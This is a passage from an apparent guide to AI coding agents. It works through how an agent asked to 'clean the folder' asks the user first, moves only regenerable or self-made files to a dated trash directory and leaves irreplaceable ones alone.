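6. Tell the user where the files are, and leave it to the user to delete them for good.

Suppose the user of the survey project asks the agent to "clean the folder", which also contains `tmp_test.py`, a script the agent left behind. After the first three steps, the agent could reply: "I made `tmp_test.py` and no longer need it. `build/` looks like output from `analysis.py`, and `run.log` is an old log. Shall I move these three to a trash folder? I'll leave `notes/`, `data/` and `.env`, because Git has no copy of them and I can't rebuild them."

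`build/` needs a little more care than it seems to, because `analysis.py` has an uncommitted edit and running it now might draw a different chart from the one in the folder. An agent that had permanently deleted the chart would discover this too late to recover it, but here the old version is still in the trash.

If the user agrees, the agent runs:

```
trash=~/agent-trash/$(date +%Y-%m-%d-%H%M%S)
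mkdir -p "$trash" && mv tmp_test.py build run.log "$trash"/
```

If nobody is there to answer, the agent should move only `tmp_test.py` and leave the other files on the list for the user to review later. The folder will be less tidy than the user wanted, but the user can finish the job in a minute.
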